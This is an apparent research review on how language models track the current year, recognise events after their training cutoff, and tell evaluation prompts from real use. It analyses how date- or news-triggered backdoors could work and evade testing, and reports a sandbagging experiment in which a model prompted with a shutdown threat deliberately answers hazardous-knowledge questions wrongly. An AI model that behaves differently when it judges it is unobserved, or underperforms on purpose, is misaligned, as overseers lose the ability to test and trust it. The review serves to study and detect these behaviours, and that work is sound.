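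In one version they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model trained on the rest gave 2021 on nine of the ten prompts, with no variation, but assigned it a probability of only 19%. In other versions they moved every number between 1000 and 9999 up or down by a fixed amount, and the declarative year moved with it. Learning to answer makes a model settle on one year, and the years in the training examples determine which year that is.

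In ordinary use, a model's answer about the date often comes from outside the model. *Dating the Model* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that correctly gave 10 July 2026 when called through the service OpenRouter with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access, because the provider had inserted the date without showing it. Anyone who repeats the declarative test through such a service may be measuring the inserted date instead of the model's own estimate.

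### No common pathway for the declarative year

Van Adrichem and colleagues also used knockouts to look for the source of the declarative year in OLMo2-7B. They used four requests. Two asked for today's date and two for the current year, in each case once as a full question and once as a label for the model to complete. Every request came in ten versions, with different examples in front of it. They scored only the first token of the year, such as "202", by its lead over all other such tokens:

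m = p(top) − Σ p(others)

The effect of a knockout is the absolute change in m. For example, if "202" starts at 0.7 and the others total 0.2, m is 0.5. If a knockout lowers "202" to 0.3 and raises the others' total to 0.4, m falls to −0.1, so the effect is 0.6.

The first token of the prompt was often the most influential position, regardless of which word it was. That probably has nothing to do with dates, since many attention heads attend to the first token when no other token is relevant, and disturbing it affects the whole computation. Apart from the first token, the important tokens and layers were fairly stable within each of the four requests but differed between requests. "Current year:" and "What is the current year?" seem to lead to the same answer by different paths.

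The contrast with tense is suggestive, but the two tests differ. The tense prompt contains a year, so the year's tokens are an obvious place for the information to be, whereas the declarative prompts require the model to produce a year they don't contain. The score also covers only the first three digits, so it could miss a knockout that changed 2023 to 2026. And the knockouts didn't include a search for a direction, the method that gave the clearest result for tense. They suggest that no simple shared pathway stands out, which is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

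### Attempts to move the year

Better evidence for two notions comes from trying to change them. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on versions of OLMo2-1B.

The simplest method was a system prompt, "The current year is [target]", for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A model with standard fine-tuning gave the target year in 50.7% of cases. A model fine-tuned with "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt did so in 94.6%, with an average error of 0.45 years. The associative year matched the target in 1.4% and 1.7% of cases, respectively. It was always between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 targets could have matched.

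The next method used the models fine-tuned on shifted years, with no date in the prompt. The last method was weight editing, which changes a small part of the model's weights to overwrite a particular association. One edit changed only the year the model associates with "The current year is", and a separate edit changed the links between many years and their tenses. In each cell below, the first year is the one the model gives, and the second is the one implied by the tense it uses.

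| Method | Target 1988 | Target 2029 | Target 2041 | Target 2223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, standard fine-tuning | 1992 / 2022 | 2029 / 2029 | 2039 / 2024 | 2223 / 2023 |
| System prompt, seen in fine-tuning | 1988 / 2022 | 2029 / 2029 | 2041 / 2024 | 2223 / 2023 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2041 / 2040 | 2223 / 2022 |
| Edit to the declarative year | 1988 / 2023 | 2029 / 2022 | 2041 / 2020 | 2223 / 2020 |
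| Edit to the associative year | 2023 / 1988 | 2023 / 2029 | 2023 / 2041 | 2022 / 2223 |

In the second row, with 1988 as the target, the system prompt gives the year as 1988, and the model answers 1988 when asked. Yet it prefers the past tense in sentences that begin "In [year] there" for every year up to 2021. If it treated 1988 as the present throughout, "In 2010 there" would refer to a time 22 years in the future and would need "will". The model first prefers the present/future forms at 2022, 34 years after the date it gave.

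Van Adrichem and colleagues also measure how far the tenses are from what the target year requires, averaged over all years y in the range:

ACE = −(1/N) Σ log p_y(correct tense)

The correct tense is past for years before the target year and present or future from the target year on. A perfect model scores 0, and one that split its probability evenly between the tenses would score 0.69 with natural logarithms. The 1988 prompt gives 0.96, which is worse than the even split. Editing the associative year lowers the score to 0.00 for the same target, but the edited model outputs 2023 when asked for the current year.

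The two edits are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, because each one changes its own year and leaves the other almost unchanged. However, they don't show that the associative year is a single value that can be adjusted. Training for that edit covered 80% of the years between the old present and the new one, and dozens of years outside that interval, so it may have changed the tense the model uses for each year separately.

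Fine-tuning on shifted years worked better than the paper's summary suggests, at least for most future targets. For targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058, the associative year came out at 2029, 2040 and 2050. For 2008, 2005 and 1988 it stayed at 2020, and the jump to 2223 failed completely. Future targets probably worked better because pre-training contains an enormous amount of past-tense text about 2008 and very little text of any kind about 2041, so the shifted examples have less to compete with. *Set the Clock* (2024) had already reported that fine-tuning Llama 2 towards a target year updated its factual answers better than prompting did.

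The two notions are also easiest to confuse when the system prompt sets the date in the near future. When it was set to 2029, the model's answer and its use of tense both indicated 2029, so a tester who tried only that year would have no reason to suspect a difference.

### Other models

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the system-prompt test on larger and newer models. Each figure is the share of the 351 target years that a measure matched exactly.

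| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The separation clearly also occurs outside OLMo 2. Qwen3.5 9B gives the stated year every time, but its tense matches that year only about 1% of the time. However, OLMo2-1B's 1.7% is near the bottom of a wide range. In Qwen3.5 27B, tense followed the prompt for more than half the target years, and in two of the smaller models tense matched more often than the answer did, slightly in one and considerably in the other. Size doesn't explain the pattern. Exact matching is also a strict standard, since a model whose tense always changed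 one year late would score zero.

In some models, a stated date often influences the associative year. But the table shows that we can't infer from a model's perfect recall of the date whether it will write as though that date were current.

### What a year condition could depend on

Saying that a model "knows the date" could therefore mean either that it gives the right year when asked or that it treats the right years as past and future when it writes. The two meanings lead to different predictions about backdoor triggers, but these predictions are inferences, because Van Adrichem and colleagues studied ordinary models and trained no backdoors.

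Suppose a backdoor has the condition year(x) ≥ 2027. If it uses whatever produces the declarative year, a system prompt with the date 2027 should activate it, and one with 2024 should keep it inactive. If it uses the associative year, changing the date in the system prompt might have very little effect. In OLMo2-1B, the year implied by the model's use of tense stayed at 2023 even when the stated date was 2223, and a test with a false date could miss a backdoor for that reason alone. A backdoor could also use neither notion and check the system prompt for certain digits.

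The methods that separate the two notions in an ordinary model could in principle also work on a backdoored one. An investigator could make the declarative edit to one copy of the model and the associative edit to another, then check which copy's planted behaviour changes. A simpler precaution is to run the tense test alongside any test that uses a false date, to find out how far the false date affected the model.

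Both notions also require a year, either given in the prompt or retained from training. A pasted news story often contains no year, and van Adrichem and colleagues found that tense did not help date events that a prompt only named.

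## Telling an event after the training cutoff from a known one

Suppose a user pastes in an undated news story about a minister's resignation and asks for a summary. If the minister resigned after the training cutoff, the model can identify the story as post-cutoff only from indirect cues, of which there are at least four, and each can mislead.

| Cue | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
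| Explicit date | "The council met on 3 May 2027" | Forecasts and science fiction also mention later years |
| Unfamiliar names | A minister who never appears in the training data | Obscure and invented people are unfamiliar too |
| Conflict with remembered facts | A story names a different chancellor from the one the model remembers | The story may be older than the remembered fact, or wrong |
| Tense | "In 2027 there was a drought" | A novel set in 2027 would use the same words |

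Each cue also fails on different texts. A date works even if the model knows nothing else about the event, but many texts have none. Unfamiliar names don't help with a sentence like "The president arrived in Paris for trade talks", which could come from almost any year. Tense helps only alongside a year, as in "In 2027 there was a drought", where the past tense conflicts with a model's associative current year.

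When a text conflicts with the latest facts in a model's training data, the conflict alone doesn't show whether the text is older or newer than those facts. Suppose the training data ends in December 2023, when Olaf Scholz was chancellor of Germany. A 2003 article that calls Gerhard Schröder the chancellor conflicts with that fact as much as a 2025 article that names Friedrich Merz. The model can date the 2003 article if it has learned when Schröder was in office. For the article about Merz, it has to choose between a later date, a mistake and fiction.

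### Why unseen does not mean future

Some models have an internal signal for unfamiliar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active at the last token of unknown names but not of known ones, and scored each feature by

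separation = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name and kept the top one, so it had to work for cities as well as songs. The best features were in the middle layers.

The chat models also use this signal. Steering Gemma 2 2B along the "unknown" direction made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer questions. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

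Ferrando and colleagues then tried the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024. The "unknown" feature was active on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the matching "known" feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13.4%. The "unknown" feature therefore missed 24% to 47% of the later songs, depending on the model. Some of the missed titles may already have been in the training data, since songwriters often reuse titles.

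False alarms are the bigger problem. The feature is also active on Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, on a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", none of which involves events after the training cutoff. On ordinary web text, it was active on 0.5% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B and 2.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. Many long web pages would therefore contain at least one apparently unfamiliar name, regardless of when they were written. This difficulty in telling invented names from new ones may also be why ordinary models sometimes call real later events fictional.

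To find out whether a signal tracks time or familiarity, a researcher has to vary the two separately. For a model with a cutoff of December 2023, the four groups might look like this:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | The Brexit referendum | A village election in 1987 |
| After the cutoff | The 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, planned years ahead | A surprise resignation in 2025 |

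Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe flags 5% of the familiar past events, 80% of the unfamiliar past events, 10% of the familiar later events and 85% of the unfamiliar later events. The two effects are

time = ½[(10 − 5) + (85 − 80)] = 5 points

familiarity = ½[(80 − 5) + (85 − 10)] = 75 points

This probe detects unfamiliarity and hardly responds to time. But a researcher who compared only famous past events with recent news would see 5% for the first and 85% for the second, and would wrongly conclude that the probe detects future events. Invented events are a useful fifth group because they are unfamiliar and have no true date.

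Events that happened after the cutoff but are still familiar to the model are the hardest to find. Most are scheduled events that text from before the cutoff discusses as plans, so that text differs from news reports in style as well as in date. One solution is to compare two models with different cutoffs, using stories that are in one model's training data but happened after the other's cutoff. Another is to fine-tune a copy of the model on some later events, which makes them familiar without changing their dates, although the fine-tuning itself also leaves a trace in the model.

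### A trace of training order

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) studied that trace by giving a model facts in a known order. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model couldn't rely on what it had learned in pre-training. In one example, the question is when "sjdhf" was born and the answer is "1st century BC". They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, for five epochs each.

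Afterwards they asked the model types of questions it had not seen in fine-tuning, such as what "sjdhf" means, and saved the activations. They averaged these within each group to get six centroids, c₁ to c₆. They then averaged the difference c₁ − c₆ over several runs and questions to get a direction. The centroids fell along this direction in the order of training. They also lay close to a straight line in a two-dimensional plot, and four separate fine-tuning runs with different aliases gave roughly parallel lines.

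Using c₁ and c₆ to define the direction nearly guarantees that those two groups end up apart, but not that the four between them fall in the right order. The direction from c₅ to c₆ also put the earlier groups in the right order. Directions based on neighbouring early groups, such as c₁ and c₂, misplaced a few groups. The signal is also a small part of the activations. The plane that best separates the six centroids contains only 1.13% of the variation in individual activations, and the groups overlap heavily in it.

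A linear probe can still tell the groups apart. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on 80% of the aliases and tested them on the rest. They also took a model with only two training stages and fine-tuned it to name the stage an alias came from.

| Test | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Probe, first group against sixth | over 90% |
| The same, with aliases like "prickly cyan mouse" and more varied wording | about 80% |
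| The same probe after 30 further passes through all the data mixed together, random-string aliases | about 63% |
| The same after mixing, phrase aliases | about 60% |
| Model reports the stage itself, two stages | 79.8% |
| Probe for the stage that contained a particular question, two stages | about 60% |

Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, where a lighter form of fine-tuning gave about 85%. The effect survived mixed training, which is surprising because nothing in the mixed data rewards the model for keeping the groups separate. The weaker signal for particular questions vanished after the same training.

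The 79.8% figure shows that a model can be trained to use the signal in its answers, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether models use it without such training.

They also checked whether the probes were detecting something simpler, such as the size of the activations or the model's confidence. They computed 13 statistics, six on the activations and seven on the output scores. For each set, they sorted the examples into bins and discarded some until both stages had equal numbers in every bin. A probe trained on the balanced data did about as well as one trained on an equally small random sample, except at two of the last ten tokens. Statistics from 20 sampled continuations of each prompt accounted for only a few percentage points of accuracy. Probes scored 50% when the training data had been mixed from the start, when the model had no fine-tuning and when the labels were shuffled.

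These checks make a simple explanation unlikely, but they don't show what the signal is. Each set of statistics was balanced separately, so some combination of size and confidence could still contribute to it.

### From never seen to recently seen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues saved the model after each training stage and compared data it had already seen with data it would see later. The groups fell in order along the same direction, from never seen, to seen some time ago, to seen most recently. A direction computed only from the difference between seen and never-seen groups also put the groups in training order. The unfamiliarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found could therefore be one end of a scale that also tracks how recently the model saw something, or the signal and the scale could both reflect some form of confidence.

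Recency affects a group's position on the scale but doesn't fully explain it. When the researchers retrained the model on one of the early groups, that group's centroid moved to the most recent end, sometimes shifting its neighbours too and reversing their order. But training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it further towards that end, and the order survived mixed training, in which the model saw every group equally recently.

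Training order also differs from calendar time. In these experiments, someone born in the first century BC could belong to the last group and count as recent. In ordinary pre-training, developers mix old and new text, so an article from 1998 can come after one from 2023. But later training stages and updates tend to use newer data, so the two orders roughly agree.

An event after the cutoff falls at the never-seen end of this scale, as far as possible from the most recently learned material, whereas a timeline would put next year right after this year. After the fourth stage, the oldest group was indistinguishable from the never-seen groups along the main direction, though another direction still separated them. With a signal of this kind, next week's news could look like something the model learned long ago and partly forgot.

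Training a backdoor on real headlines from after the cutoff adds those headlines to the model's training data, but other headlines from the same week remain unseen. Anyone investigating such a model would therefore need headlines that were not among its training examples.

### Events as clues to the current year

If a model could date events reliably, it could compare an event's date with its estimate of the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this in two ways on the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2.

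The first test used 29 openings that each name an event from 2010 to 2028 without giving its year, such as "During the Paris climate talks, there". If the models dated the events, the probability of "is", "are" and "will" should have risen for events near or after the December 2023 cutoff. None of the four models showed a clear rise. Past tense dominated throughout, and more strongly in the fine-tuned versions.

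This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only seven of the openings concern events after 2023 and two of those are ambiguous. "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there" is meant to refer to 2028, but Los Angeles also hosted the games in 1932 and 1984, so "were" is a sensible continuation. The opening about a US presidential election campaign won by Trump has the same wording for 2016 and 2024. However, the models also preferred the past tense for events with only one possible date, like the World Cup hosted by the US, Canada and Mexico.

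In the second test, van Adrichem and colleagues asked the models for the latest instance of each of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent Winter Olympics host or Nobel Peace Prize winner. They worded each question three ways and determined the years in which each answer would have been correct.

| Response | Base models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as of the cutoff | 4% | 25% |
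| Declined to answer | 0% | 54% |
| Invented or invalid | 15% | 5% |

Most of the remaining answers were real but out of date, as were 81% of the base models' responses. The implied years varied widely between facts.

This limits how useful conflict is as a cue. If a model's "most recent" Olympics is two games behind, an article about the last games before its cutoff will conflict with its memory, even if the article was in its training data. The model may know about the later games but fail to name them when asked for the latest. Neither test can cover events far in the future, because nobody can write factual questions about events that haven't happened.

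### Telling a model to forget

A tester might try to make a model treat known events as unseen by telling it to ignore everything after some date. If this worked, forecasting researchers could test a model's predictions on events whose outcomes are already known. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, used prompts that tell the model its memory ends on 31 December of a given year. One prompt adds that even if something seems familiar or widely known, the model must assume it never learned it.

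Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared this pretended ignorance with the real thing. They gave nine models forecasting questions with yes-or-no outcomes, of which 201 were settled before every model's cutoff and 276 after. They scored a forecast p by

Brier score = (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and lower is better. If an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets. It closed 48% of the gap and left 52%. For business questions it closed 91%, but for politics only 33%, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

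Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because human forecasters scored about the same on the earlier questions (0.232) as on the later ones (0.243), whereas the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. Models trained specifically for step-by-step reasoning had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064), even though almost 99% of their written reasoning didn't refer to forbidden information. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check whether it is using that information.

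One comparison by Li and colleagues comes close to the two-model design described above. It uses questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's September 2024 cutoff but mostly within the period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on them and DeepSeek 0.136 (lower is better). On questions settled after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so DeepSeek's advantage on the earlier questions probably came from having the outcomes in its training data. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, so its training data may also lack the outcomes of a few of the late-2024 questions.

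*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage directly, as the share of questions on which a model gave the true outcome despite a cutoff set before the event.

| Model | Cutoff 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.60% | 13.11% | 7.19% | 22.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.00% | 11.48% | 5.23% | 20.50% |
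| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.00% | 41.80% | 40.52% | 42.00% |

This measure counts every correct answer as a leak, even if it was just a good forecast. An event's outcome is sometimes obvious the day before, which could explain part of the steep fall for GPT-5.4 and Claude. Gemini's rate hardly changes with the gap, which looks more like real leakage.

"Use only information available before May 1, 2009" reduced leakage more than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better when placed before the question. The weaker wording is similar to stating a date in a system prompt. Training reduced leakage far more than prompting did. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to criticise answers that used later information, its average leakage fell from 76.75% to 0.75%. This shows a change in the model's outputs, but the model may still have the later knowledge.

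In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred. They set cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event's year and counted "no" as a success. A plain cutoff instruction succeeded 72.0% of the time on average. The success rate rose to 89.5% when the model first stated its cutoff and then recalled relevant facts from before that date.

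Every event in this test is later than the stated cutoff. A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100%, so the result doesn't show that the model separates earlier events from later ones. Questions about events before the cutoff, where the right answer is "yes", would have tested that.

For a backdoor triggered by news, an early date in the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for text the model has never seen. The model retains what it learned about later events, and this can affect its behaviour even when its answer doesn't mention them. Real news from after the training cutoff avoids this problem, and almost three years of it are now available for a model whose training data ends in December 2023.

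### False alarms when later events are rare

Even a fairly accurate detector of later events would be wrong most of the time if such events were rare in its input. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts concern events after the cutoff, and that a detector is right 90% of the time on each kind of prompt. It flags 90 of the 100 later prompts and 990 of the other 9,900, which makes 1,080 flags. Only 90 of them, or 8.3%, are correct. In general,

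share of flags that are correct = rh / (rh + (1 − r)f)

Here r is the share of prompts about later events, h is the share of those that the detector flags, and f is the share of other prompts that it flags by mistake. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, half the flags are correct when r is 10%, and 90% are correct when r is 50%. Such a detector might be adequate in a service that summarises the day's news and nearly useless in one that mostly helps with homework. At r = 1%, with h unchanged, f would have to be about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct.

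The assumed 90% is also generous. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reached that figure with equal numbers of early and late aliases, all in prompts of the same form. The feature that Ferrando and colleagues found was active on only 53% to 76% of later songs.

If a backdoor's trigger were this noisy, the planted behaviour would appear on 990 ordinary prompts and fail to appear on 10 of the 100 it was meant for. Such a backdoor would be much easier to find than one with a fixed-string trigger. A tester who ran 100 ordinary prompts would expect to see the behaviour about ten times, and would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of not seeing it at all.

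That calculation holds only if false alarms are spread evenly over ordinary prompts, which is unlikely. If the trigger relies on unfamiliarity, they will cluster in prompts about minor historical figures, small towns and invented characters. A test set of maths and coding problems might contain almost none of these, so fiction and local history would be better places to look. A tester who first saw the behaviour in a story about an imaginary city might reasonably conclude that the trigger was fiction. Testing all four groups of events and the invented ones would show whether time had any effect.

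## How a model represents being tested or deployed

A prompt can state a date or describe an event, but usually nothing in it shows for certain whether a real person will use the answer. The same school maths problem could come from a benchmark or from a pupil, so a model can at best estimate how likely a prompt is to come from real use. Researchers call the ability to tell test prompts from real use "evaluation awareness". The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

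### Clues in the prompt

The estimate can draw on at least four kinds of clue:

- Wording: terms such as "benchmark" or "evaluator"
- Layout: a rigid template, such as a question with four lettered options
- Topic: subjects that are common in tests, such as school arithmetic or situations where lying pays
- Plausibility: a scenario too convenient to be real, such as a struggling trading firm that happens to receive an illegal stock tip

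*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges signal a test. A stated date that looks false may be another sign. These clues can mislead, because real users paste in exam questions and companies send real work to models in rigid templates.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) adds closed questions to a transcript, counts each answer v as 1 for "evaluation" and 0 for "deployment", and averages the K answers:

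P(eval) = (1/K) Σ vₖ

The benchmark's score is the fraction of the model's 20 answers that are "evaluation", so 15 such answers give 0.75. A question that mentions evaluation may itself suggest that one is taking place, so three of the 20 questions don't mention it. A probe on the model's activations doesn't require asking any questions.

### Building a probe from matched pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts, using pairs from earlier work. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one includes a phrase like "You are talking to a real user:" and the other a phrase like "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". For each pair they subtracted the evaluation prompt's activation at the last token from the deployment prompt's. They then averaged the differences and scaled the result to length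 1:

v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

Here xᵢ⁺ is the deployment prompt in pair i, xᵢ⁻ is the evaluation prompt, and n is 16. The score of a new prompt is how far its activation extends along this direction:

s(x) = a(x) · v̂

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and there were two pairs, with deployment activations (4, 5) and (6, 4) and evaluation activations (2, 0) and (2, 1). The differences are (2, 5) and (4, 3). Their average is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt at (5, 5) scores 7 and one at (2, 1) scores 2, so the first is more deployment-like.

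Most of these studies report AUROC, the share of all possible pairs of one test prompt and one deployment prompt that the probe ranks correctly. For example, if a probe is meant to score deployment prompts higher, and it gives two test prompts scores of 1 and 4 and two deployment prompts scores of 3 and 6, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order.

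### Six probes for Llama-3.3-70B

Nguyen and colleagues built six kinds of probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each at all 80 layers. They tested them on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, which labels each prompt as testing or deployment. The four best probes came from these training sets:

| Training set | Items | Example | Best AUROC |
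|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, right against wrong answers | 280 | Does this prompt come from testing or deployment? | 0.829 |
| Simple contrastive | 203 | Are you aware you're undergoing an evaluation? | 0.816 |
| Truthful statements | 612 | Are cells the complex units of life? | 0.795 |
| Theory of mind and user requests | 538 | Which of these two prompts comes from a test? | 0.794 |

A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. However, Nguyen and colleagues picked each probe's best layer using the same 400 prompts that gave its final score, but tried the random direction only at the layer already chosen. The comparison therefore favours the trained probes. The SAD probe also came from part of the same dataset.

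A more serious doubt is that these probes may partly detect whether a prompt has a single correct answer, which is more common in tests than in chat. The truthful statements have nothing to do with testing, yet they gave a direction almost as good as the one from the questions about being evaluated. The best direction came from the SAD set, where the right answer is "testing" for some prompts and "deployment" for others, so it seems mainly to contrast right answers with wrong ones. A second SAD probe, built by contrasting "testing" answers with "deployment" answers, was not among the top four.

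Nguyen and colleagues then kept the cut-off score that had worked best on SAD and applied the probes to other benchmarks and to WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT. The simple contrastive probe transferred best. It misclassified some real requests that resembled benchmark problems, such as a request to find the three least common values in a list.

They also ran this probe on four sets of prompts that test models for deception. It classified as tests 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94.2% of those about hiding abilities, 80.59% of the role-play prompts and 37.04% of a set called AI Liar. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AI Liar's figure is lower because its situations are short and realistic. In two of the sets, the probe tended to rate scripted conversations in which the assistant deceived someone as more test-like than honest ones. This is odd for a probe that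 detects testing, since both versions belong to the same test.

Steering with the probes changed very little. Nguyen and colleagues told the model that it was being evaluated and would be shut down if it seemed too capable, and asked it to get as many answers wrong as possible. Its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 58.6% to 15.6%.

Pushing the activations along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was deployed recovered 83%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the activations in general.

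Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't use these directions when it underperforms. This is plausible, because the prompt included an instruction to answer badly, which the model could follow without using them. The pushes may also have been too small. The probe directions have length 1 and were multiplied by at most 1, while activations in large models are usually much longer.

### Purpose and format separated

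Benchmarks and chat messages differ in more than their purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested how much of a probe's success comes from layout, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four sets of prompts that cross purpose with format:

- Benchmark questions in their usual format, from three standard benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K)
- Opening user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared
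- The same kind of user messages, rewritten by another model as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems
- The opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations

Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the ordinary user messages, with 1,076 prompts in each set. She trained one probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat, and a second, "paired" probe on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

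| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual openings | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Real use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe looks almost perfect on the sets it was trained on, but its success disappears once format is held fixed. Among prompts in benchmark format, it flags 98.8% of the tests and 94.5% of the real requests, which gives an accuracy of about 52% if both are equally common. Among casual prompts it flags nothing, so its accuracy is 50%. The separate effects of purpose and format are

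purpose = ½[(98.8 − 94.5) + (0 − 0)] ≈ 2 points

format = ½[(98.8 − 0) + (94.5 − 0)] ≈ 97 points

Results at the other layers were nearly the same. The probe still flagged about 0% of user messages when they were rewritten in a formal, academic tone with the same layout, so it responds to templates rather than formality. Some of the early rewrites also included answers by accident. Removing these raised the share flagged from 55–70% to 94–95%.

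For the paired probe, the same calculation gives about 96 points for purpose and 3 for format. Devbunova concludes that a probe can find a real signal of context if its training separates purpose from format. The evidence for this is limited because the paired probe was tested only on other prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and the rewriting model's style. It also classed all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as real use, although people wrote them to test models. A probe that detected testing in general should have flagged at least some of them.

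The labels are also debatable because they record where each prompt came from, which may not be clear from the text. A sensible person would probably call a user's request a test if it were laid out as a four-option exam question, and nothing in the opening line of a MuTual dialogue shows that it comes from a test. Some of the usual probe's errors would therefore be reasonable guesses from the text, but the errors still show that the probe has very little information beyond the format.

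Asking models directly gives a similar result. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 32 open models classify Devbunova's prompts, and the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.644 and 0.491 respectively.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the internal signal is more robust than the model's answers. When they reworded SAD prompts, Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But rewording can leave a prompt's topic intact, and this test didn't use Devbunova's four sets, so it doesn't show that the probe is independent of format.

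### Whether matched pairs answer the objection

Heidari and colleagues avoid half of the problem by matching the two sides of each of their 16 pairs in task, style and length. The probe direction therefore can't simply be the difference between a multiple-choice template and a chat message. They tested the direction on six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, with prompts they hadn't used to build it.

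The prompts for real use came from WildChat, and the test prompts came from GSM8K (school maths), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MASK (prompts that pressure a model to say something false). The AUROC figures compare only MASK with WildChat, using 100 prompts from each, repeated over ten samples. GSM8K and TruthfulQA were used to set the cut-off for a separate accuracy measure.

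At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5. MASK prompts are mostly role-play scenarios, such as one where a supermarket manager's boss wants a closure blamed on safety. The probe therefore isn't limited to detecting lettered options.

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat prompts still differ in topic, style and length. They think these differences are unlikely to dominate the probe because it was built from matched pairs. But a direction built from such pairs can still line up with another property when applied to other prompts. The random-direction control can't rule this out, since a random direction is unlikely to line up with any particular property. A direction built from true and false statements would be a harder comparison, because one did well on SAD.

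In Nemotron-49B, one of the six models, averaging the probe's score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK in the middle and late layers. The probe separated the groups, but in the opposite order to what Heidari and colleagues expected from the other two benchmarks. A direction that meant "this is a test" should give the same order on every benchmark, so this result is a reason for caution about interpreting the probe's direction that way.

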